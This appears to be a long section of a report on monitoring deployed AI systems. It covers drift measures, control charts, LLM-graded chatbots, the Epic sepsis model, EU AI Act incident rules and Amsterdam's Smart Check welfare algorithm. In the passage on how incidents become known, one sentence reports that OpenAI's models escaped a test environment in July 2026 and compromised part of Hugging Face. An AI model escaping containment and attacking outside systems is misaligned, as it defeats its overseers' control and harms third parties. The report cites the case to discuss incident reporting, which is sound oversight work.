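| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How often its recommendations are wrong |
| Operational | Is the service reliable? | Hours when caseworkers could not open it |
| Human factors | How do people and the system interact? | How often caseworkers override it |
| Security | Can someone attack or misuse it? | Attempts to find out which answers avoid a check |
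| Compliance | Does its use follow the rules? | Whether every applicant received the required notice |
| Large-scale impacts | What does it do to people's lives more widely? | Whether fewer eligible families apply |

Workshop participants said they had no trusted standards for what to measure or how. They also shared little information. A model's developer often cannot see how customers use it, the customers cannot see inside the model, and neither has much incentive to report incidents. Some participants did not know where to report a model that misbehaved, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

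The longest list of unsolved problems concerned human factors, such as how people change their behaviour after months with a system. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a sign that researchers have neglected them. That seems right, since an office can easily buy software that records when a model was offline, but not software that shows whether caseworkers have stopped thinking about the model's recommendations. However, the overview collects opinions and does not measure how common these problems are.

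### Changes in the applications

Drift can make a model perform worse even if nobody changes the model. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the right answer does not, as when more seasonal workers apply for benefits. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes, as when a larger share of applications is invalid but valid and invalid applications each look the same as before. In concept drift, the right answer for the same inputs changes. If the city raises its income limit, an application that a caseworker should have refused last year may now be valid.

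The office can look for a change in inputs without knowing any right answers. One common measure, which banks use to check credit scores, is the population stability index (PSI). The office sorts applications into bins and compares each bin's share now, p, with its share in an earlier period, q:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Suppose it sorts applicants by their source of income:

| Source of income | Last year (q) | This year (p) | (p − q) × ln(p/q) |
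|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| No earnings | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Seasonal work | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a small change and one above 0.25 is a large change. These thresholds stay the same however many applications there are. With only 100 applications in each year, chance alone would produce a value of 0.06 or more about one time in five, but with 1,000 it almost never would.

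The PSI can also be small when there is a real problem. Suppose the model recommends granting or refusing each application and is wrong for 6% of seasonal workers, whose payslips it misreads, and for 1% of everyone else. The change in the table would raise its overall error rate from 2% to 2.5%, or 50 more wrong recommendations per 10,000 applications. A much larger shift between two groups with the same error rate would leave the overall rate unchanged. If the city raised the income limit while the same kinds of people applied, the PSI would stay at zero no matter how many recommendations became wrong.

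Dolin and colleagues propose testing for drift first and then, if the data have changed, testing whether performance has fallen by more than a preset limit. This saves work, because the office needs fewer correct answers to check the system against while the data are not changing. But to detect concept drift, it needs those answers from the start.

### Reviewing a sample and setting an alarm

To measure the model's errors directly, the office can have experienced staff redo a random sample of decisions without seeing the model's decisions, as it does for its caseworkers. Redoing 200 decisions a month at 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours. The office then plots the number of errors on a control chart, a graph with a limit that triggers an alarm when crossed. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s.

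If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, a sample of 200 contains four errors on average, but some months will have seven and others one. Engineers often place the limit three standard deviations above the average, which here means an alarm at ten errors. A limit of two standard deviations would mean an alarm at eight:

| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average time to an alarm after errors double to 4% |
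|---|---|---|
| 8 errors | 20 months | 1.8 months |
| 10 errors | 11 years | 3.6 months |

*A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes the same trade-off between fast detection and few false alarms. The right limit depends on how much harm a late detection or a false alarm would do. A false alarm might take up a few days of an analyst's time, while a two-month delay at 4% would mean more than 30 extra wrong recommendations, so the lower limit looks better. It would be a poor choice if every alarm meant switching the model off. The office should decide how to respond to an alarm before the first one occurs, or staff will be tempted to explain it away.

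### How many cases it takes

The control chart works with fairly few cases because it assumes that the office already knows the normal error rate. An office that has to estimate the rate in both periods needs many more. The number of reviewed cases per period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the office needs roughly 1,140 reviewed cases in each period. For a rise from 2% to 3%, it needs about 3,800.

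The office can review 1,140 of 10,000 applications a year, but it cannot review that many from a small group. If 500 applicants a year need an interpreter, the office would have to review all their applications for more than two years to reach the 1,140 needed for a single period. If it compared one full year with the next, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if the error rate for this group went from 2% to more than 5%.

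An overall average can hide such a rise, as Dolin and colleagues warn, but watching many groups separately causes false alarms. If the office tests 20 groups at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Stricter tests reduce this risk but need even more cases per group. For small groups, the office would do better to read every complaint and interview some applicants. Ten interviews are too few to establish an error rate, but they could reveal that the model misreads translated documents.

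### When the right answer is late, missing or altered

Reviewers can recheck a benefit decision within a day, but many outcomes take longer to learn. A bank may wait years to see whether a borrower repays. If the benefits office measured the model's performance by successful appeals, and appeals took nine months, its figures would describe the model as it was nine months ago.

Other outcomes are never observed. If the model only selects applications for checking, and 300 of its 1,000 selections turn out to be invalid, the office does not know how many invalid applications it paid among the other 9,000. To estimate that number, it could check a random 300 of them after payment, so that no family waits for money. If six were invalid, the total among the 9,000 would probably be between 70 and 390. That range is wide, but without the sample the office would have no estimate.

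Staff who act on a prediction can change the outcome. For example, a hospital model might warn about 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. If doctors treat the patients and prevent 20 of those cases, the hospital's records will show that only 20 of the 100 warnings came true. The doctors' successful use of the model therefore makes it look half as accurate as it is.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) includes a set of simulations in which a model's true accuracy stayed the same while its alerts led doctors to treat more patients. When the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65%. A hospital that relied on this figure might retrain or abandon a model that was helping its patients.

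The most direct remedy is to hide the predictions for some randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them, but that is hard to defend once doctors rely on the model. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back. In the example above, adding the 20 prevented cases among 100 warnings would raise the measured 20% to the true 40%. The method recovered the true figures in their simulations, but real hospitals would need a sound estimate of how well the treatment works. Nobody can fully test whether such an estimate has left something out. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient.

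In the benefits office, the distortion could instead make the model look more accurate. This would happen if the office recorded every withdrawal as an invalid claim it had stopped, because the valid application the woman withdrew would then count as invalid.

### Systems that write text

Generative systems are harder to measure because a question can have many acceptable answers, and the system may answer the same question differently the next day. Suppose the benefits office adds a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about the rules. Staff cannot read every conversation, so the office might have another language model grade the answers.

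That grader makes mistakes too. Say it flags 80% of the wrong answers and also 5% of the right ones. If 2% of answers are wrong, it will flag 6.5% of all answers, and most of its flags will be mistaken. If the share of wrong answers doubles to 4%, the flagged share rises only to 8%. The office can correct for this:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (share of errors caught − false-flag rate)

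Suppose a grading model flags 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers and 5% of its correct ones. If it flags 6.5% of all answers, the estimated error rate is (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 2%. This estimate depends heavily on the grader's error rates. If it really flagged 6% of correct answers, the chatbot's true error rate would be 0.7%. People therefore have to grade a random sample of the same answers to measure the grader's error rates, and repeat this whenever the provider changes either model. The grader may also make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

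User reports can reveal problems nobody thought to look for, but they are a poor measure of how common a problem is. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. An applicant who gets a confident wrong answer may not complain, because she has no reason to doubt it. If the chatbot wrongly tells her she does not qualify, she may never apply.

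A third method is to analyse how people use a system without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that analysts see the groups. Rao and colleagues note that Clio cannot establish what a user intended, that its findings may not apply to other companies' systems, and that conversations do not show what users did afterwards. Protecting privacy also removes detail, so a tool that reports only large groups will not show a fault that affected five applicants.

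*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers focus on whether outputs are correct and neglect what happens after people use them. It recommends field tests, in which researchers observe people using a system in its ordinary setting. In the benefits office, a researcher could follow 50 applicants who had used the chatbot and count how many submitted a complete application. The paper does not show that field tests find more faults than other methods, but a field test would at least include the applicant who gave up, if the office could still contact her.

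### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have more experience than most organisations in measuring how predictive AI performs in use. Their best-known case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic, a large US supplier of electronic patient records, released a model that hundreds of hospitals went on to use. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis so that doctors can start treatment early.

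University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), they report an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Jercich writes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the findings.

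Part of the disagreement was over what counted as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it identified cases from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the same model with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

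Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. It also addressed earlier criticisms of the method, including the use of antibiotic orders as a warning sign. Such orders often mean that a doctor already suspects an infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. To compare them, they set the alert threshold in each so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

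| Health system | AUC | Score needed for an alert | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four hospitals, where the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But if Michigan had used Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but more false alarms per true alarm than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. A hospital therefore cannot rely on another hospital's results, or on the AUC alone.

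Alerts remain a burden, because staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. But when the model was right, its alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the earlier alerts saved lives.

The study's method of identifying sepsis was also imperfect. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a case that both the doctors and the model missed did not count against the model. An alert might also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which would help the patient meet the definition and make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect is unlikely to have distorted the results much, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the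 new version came into use and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one.

As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations used the new version. More than 100 still used the original, four years after the Michigan test.

### How many hospitals check their models

Local testing seems to be spreading. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report what US hospitals with predictive AI said about their own checks:

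| Check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias in 2023. These are close to the figures for all or most models, so comparing them with the 82% and 74%, which come from a different column, would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

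The survey probably also overstates how much hospitals monitor their models. Only about half of hospitals responded in 2024, usually through the head of IT, and nobody verified the answers. A hospital that looked at one model once could report that it monitors some of its models. Of those who responded, 18% did not know whether their hospital monitored its models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* notes that in 2023, well-resourced hospitals tested their models more often than rural hospitals and those in deprived areas. Errors may therefore be most likely to go unnoticed at the hospitals least able to check their models.

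Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. The most common use was writing up consultations from recordings. The study did not cover testing, so it does not show how many of these hospitals check whether the notes are right.

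The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has begun to look at how AI devices perform in use. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found post-release monitoring plans for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the agency. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It asked hospitals and manufacturers which measures they use, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look and how they respond when performance falls. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA described the request as a basis for discussion, not draft or final guidance, so the request gave manufacturers no new duty to monitor their devices.

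## When is an assessment revised, and how do incidents feed into it?

An organisation should revise its impact assessment when a fact or prediction behind it no longer holds. In the benefits office, any of these events could have that effect:

| Trigger | Example | What the office has to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose | The city wants to use the scores to choose families for home visits | Everything, starting with whether to use the model at all |
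| New group of people | The office extends the model to disability benefits | Who may suffer harm, and how |
| Changed model or settings | The provider releases a new version | How often each harm is likely to occur |
| Measured drift | Errors in the monthly sample reach the alarm limit | What has changed, and whom the extra errors affect |
| Incident | A tenant loses her home after a wrong refusal | How severe the harm is, and why the safeguards failed |
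| New law | The city raises the income limit | Whether the model still applies the right rule |
| Fixed date | A year has passed since the last review | Assumptions that nobody measures, such as staffing |

Changes in settings are easy to miss. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical retailer whose personnel department lowers the cut-off for its shortlist in the vendor's settings menu. This may change the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. If the benefits office lowered its cut-off so that the same model selected 1,500 applications a year instead of 1,000, it would hold 500 more payments.

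Updating one AI system can also make another system that uses its output perform worse. In another of the cases, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to raise the alarm when a patient deteriorates on the ward. The second system uses the first one's estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarm. When the vendor of the first system retrains it, the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients, but the ward system now receives scores unlike those in its tests and may perform worse. Neither vendor would notice this by testing only its own product, so the hospital needs a list of which systems use which outputs.

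### A silent update in the benefits office

Suppose the model recommends granting or refusing each of the office's 10,000 yearly applications and is wrong in 2% of cases. On 1 March, without telling the office, the provider replaces it with a version that is wrong in 4% of cases. The monthly review would take nearly two months on average to raise an alarm.

The office could find out sooner by running the same 400 old files through the model every week. An unchanged scoring model should give each file the same score as before, so any difference suggests an update. If staff know the right answers, they can also check whether the new version is worse. Say the old version got eight files wrong. The new version gets two of those right but makes ten new mistakes, for a total of 16. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen by chance only about 4% of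 the time.

Seven of the ten new mistakes are refusals of seasonal workers who qualify. The best response is to return to the old version, as OpenAI did after a faulty ChatGPT update in 2025, but the office can do this only if the provider still offers that version. Otherwise it could restrict the model and have caseworkers decide seasonal workers' applications without it. If these applications are 30% of the total and each takes 20 minutes, caseworkers would need about 83 hours a month. If the office withdrew the model entirely, they would need about 280 hours a month to decide all applications, which is the work of two full-time caseworkers.

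If the office keeps the new version for other applicants, it has to revise its estimate of wrong recommendations and name seasonal workers as a group at risk. It should also reopen the refusals made since 1 March, because correcting the assessment does not help people who have already lost their benefits.

The amended AI Act requires providers to have written agreements with the companies that supply their models, covering the information and technical access the providers need. That duty does not extend to the provider's customers, so the office would have to put advance notice of updates and access to the previous version into its own contract.

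### Who decides, and on what rule

The analyst and the team leader should each be able to pause the model without asking anyone, because a pause wastes some working hours, while a wrong refusal can leave someone without a home. Restarting it should require approval from the director of social services, who originally accepted the remaining risk. The manager who bought the model has too much interest in its success to make either decision alone.

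The office should write its stopping rule before launch. A usable rule would contain:

- a measure and a limit, such as eight errors in the monthly sample or one eviction after a wrong refusal;
- a named person who must act, a deputy, and a deadline;
- the action, such as a closer check after a sample alarm and an immediate pause after an eviction;
- how staff will work without the model, and who will pay for the hours;
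- what happens to decisions the faulty model has already influenced;
- what evidence a restart requires, and who approves it.

The eight-error limit sometimes raises a false alarm, so reaching it should lead to a check before a shutdown. The paid hours matter most because, without them, stopping the model would delay everyone's payments, and the director would have a good reason to keep a faulty model running.

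### The duty to update

Article 27(2) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Union's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires a deployer to update its assessment if the deployer "considers" that any of the required parts has changed or is out of date. The article sets no review date, so a deployer that never measures its model's errors may never consider anything out of date. Canada's directive is stricter because it requires federal departments to review their assessments on a schedule, as well as when a system's functionality or scope changes. Scheduled reviews can become a formality, but they do require someone to return to the assessment.

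Nobody can measure compliance with the EU duty yet, because it starts on 2 December 2027. Hospitals were slow to replace Epic's original sepsis model, which gives some reason for concern but does not show how often organisations revise their assessments. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare the dates of assessments with those of changes to the systems. This may be possible in Canada, where departments publish their assessments, but it will be hard to do for EU banks, which need not publish theirs.

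### Monitoring plans and serious incidents

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale, following a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission was going to issue a binding template for these plans. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the July amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. The provider cannot know that a refusal was wrong unless the benefits office tells it, whatever the plan contains.

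Providers must also report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Union's *Article 73* sets these deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

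| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider must report sooner if it establishes earlier that the system caused, or probably caused, the incident. It may send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. A provider that returns to an old version should therefore keep a copy of the faulty one. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

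The silent update might not count as a serious incident. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions. These count as serious incidents only if they lead to one of the listed harms. Wrong refusals could qualify if they amounted to unlawful discrimination or seriously damaged someone's health. A few refusals that the office corrected within a week probably would not. The Commission had not published its final guidance by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

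The start date of Articles 72 and 73 is also unclear. The amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 27 but not the part with these two articles, which kept their start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in a tracker of digital laws, lists them as in force since then for AI in certain regulated products.

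However, the rules that classify welfare, hiring and credit systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the provider of the benefits model probably has no duty to report incidents before then. Older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to avoid redesigning them, even when a redesign would fix a fault.

### Approving updates in advance

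Under the EU AI Act, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes the provider defined and documented in the original assessment are exempt, but that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A provider might argue that a phrase as vague as "periodic retraining" covered the faulty update to the benefits model.

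The US FDA has a more developed version of this idea, called a predetermined change control plan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the agency's rules assumed a device would stay largely the same after approval, and makers generally had to apply again to change one. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the updates it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect safety. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without a new application. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan does not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

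*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under such a plan. The software, Fibresolve, checks CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if those details are missing.

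The new version had to detect more than 30% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of the others. The plan also fixed how much worse than version 1 it could be: the test had to rule out a loss of ten percentage points on either measure. Both versions analysed the same 300 patients:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it detected | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
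| Other patients whom it correctly cleared | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed, but the test did not show that it was better. The confidence interval for the change in detection runs from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better. The margin is generous, since a version whose true detection rate was five points lower could pass a large enough test. The patient data date from 2005 to 2018, so the result is weaker evidence about today's patients and scanners. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

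Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. About three-quarters of the plans described how the maker would notify users of changes. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% included writing to customers directly. Some hospitals might therefore learn of an update only if they reread the instructions.

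### How incidents become known

Anyone in the street could see the stranded taxis in San Francisco, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. A wrong refusal of benefits is also hard to notice, because the applicant may not know that it was wrong or that a model was involved.

Mandatory reporting works only if the provider recognises an incident and the law covers it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required OpenAI to report this incident but may not require reports of future ones.

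Complaints can reveal a fault sooner than sampling does. A debt adviser who sees three similar refusals in a week may spot the faulty update before the monthly review does. Caseworkers may notice it too, and they need someone to report it to other than the manager who bought the model. Journalists can connect cases from several cities, each of which might look like an isolated mistake to the office concerned.

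For each incident, the office should check whether its assessment listed the harm, whether the harm is more common than estimated, and whether the promised safeguard worked. If a seasonal worker's appeal took three months instead of the promised two weeks, the model may need no change, but the office has to correct what it wrote about appeals.

### Why incident counts are not rates

Public databases let an office learn from other organisations' failures. People submit reports, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group them by incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. The EU wants its reporting rules to fit with the OECD's work, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*.

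The number of incidents in such a database depends on how much people use AI and how many harms reach the news, as well as on how dangerous the systems are:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

With invented figures for one kind of chatbot, the count can rise tenfold while the chatbot becomes safer:

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 10 million |
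| Harms | 100 | 500 |
| Share of harms recorded | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 100 |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 50 |

The databases usually cannot show how often a system is used, and nobody knows what share of harms they miss. Comparisons between fields are also unreliable, because a car crash is more likely to make the news than a wrong refusal in a small town. One well-documented case from another city is still enough reason for the benefits office to add a harm to its list, but failing to find one is a poor reason to leave the harm out.

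## What did Amsterdam's test of a welfare algorithm show?

Amsterdam published what it expected from a welfare algorithm, tested the algorithm twice and let journalists examine the results, so outsiders can compare the city's expectations with what happened. Such cases are rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that researchers have independently evaluated few of the AI systems that public agencies use in employment and welfare.

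### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every welfare application and can send a suspicious one to investigators. They may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home, and the money may arrive late. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, reports a city adviser's estimate that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to do the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the applications it did investigate.

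Smart Check used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a score, so staff can see why an application scored high. But a feature can still act as a proxy for nationality, which the city had to test for separately. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

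A flag did not by itself lead to a refusal. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government database, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone from another department made the decision.

### The precautions and the objections

The city carried out a data protection impact assessment, the Dutch government's rights assessment (FRAIA) and an AI impact assessment. It trained staff to resist automation bias. Its data protection officer, a city commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city's general guidance, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), also warns that biased models can lead to discrimination.

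The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, objected to the plan after the city presented it in late 2021. The council criticized the use of age as a risk factor and the lack of democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it called for the project to end. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Elected city councillors heard about it only in March 2023, when the city planned to start the pilot.

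Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting the model's bias against migrants as a whole could still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

### The trial without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, but their findings did not affect the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

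The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, making some past cases count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula, in which each case's weight is the number of such cases one would expect if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by the actual number. With invented figures for 1,000 past investigations, the weights would be:

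| Past cases | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 208 | 0.87 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 192 | 1.20 |
| Western, worth investigating | 280 | 312 | 1.11 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 320 | 288 | 0.90 |

Before weighting, 60% of the non-Western cases and 47% of the Western ones were worth investigating. After weighting, both shares were 52%, which should make the model less likely to give high scores for features common among non-Western applicants.

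Reweighting removed most of the gap between nationalities. The gap between men and women remained, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Amsterdam later said its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children. This supports de Zwart's general warning, although he had named different groups.

### Five ways to compare two groups

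Whether the first model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants depends partly on what one counts. The first four rows below use the figures that Lighthouse Reports published, and the miss rates follow from them:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged: flags as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
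| False positive share: wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: people wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Miss rate: people not flagged, as a share of those who did need investigating | 56% | 41% |

The model flagged 44% of non-Dutch applicants whose applications did not need investigating, compared with 26% of Dutch applicants in the same position. It also disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on every other measure except the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants.

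The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. This choice is defensible, but it does not give everyone who did not need investigating the same risk of being flagged. Going by the figures, 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases were worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all cases in each group, the risk for people who did not need investigating would be 28% if they were Dutch and 37% if they were not.

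### When the measures cannot all be equal

The conflict follows from an identity that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes from work by Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who need investigating. Let d be the false discovery rate and m the miss rate. Then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × d/(1 − d) × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same d and m but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly (d is zero) or never flags anyone correctly. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) also requires the decision not to flag someone to be equally reliable in both groups. All the conditions can then be met only if the base rates are equal or the model separates the two kinds of case perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs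 in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for risk scores. They also showed that all their conditions can be approximately met only when one of the special cases approximately holds.

Any two of the three can still be equal across the two groups. For example, if 470 of 1,000 Dutch applicants and 600 of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants need investigating, a model could have a false positive rate of 20% and a false discovery rate of 40% in both groups. But it would then find 159 of the 470 Dutch cases (34%) and only 120 of the 600 non-Dutch cases (20%).

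Reducing one kind of bias does not have to increase another, although Lighthouse Reports writes that it "invariably" will. If a better model halved both the wrong flags and the misses in each group, all five gaps in the table would shrink. The mathematics only prevents all of them from reaching zero at once. Amsterdam, however, reweighted the data without gaining any new information about applicants, and the gap in the false discovery rate did grow.

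### The live pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications, with real consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports says this took place from June to August 2023, while the city's own pages give April as the start. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

The city had published its main expectations beforehand in the Algorithm Register, and its internal documents contained a financial forecast:

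| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| More equal treatment than under caseworkers for almost all sensitive characteristics | New gaps appeared, to the disadvantage of women and Dutch nationals |
| Better than staff at finding applications to investigate | Hardly any better, according to the journalists |
| Fewer needless investigations | More investigations, according to the journalists |
| €2.4 million saved a year, and up to 125 people spared debt collection | Unknown, because the city stopped the project |

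The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It says that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Fewer false positives are hard to reconcile with more investigations and an unchanged success rate. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published their data and code, while the city's summary gives no figures.

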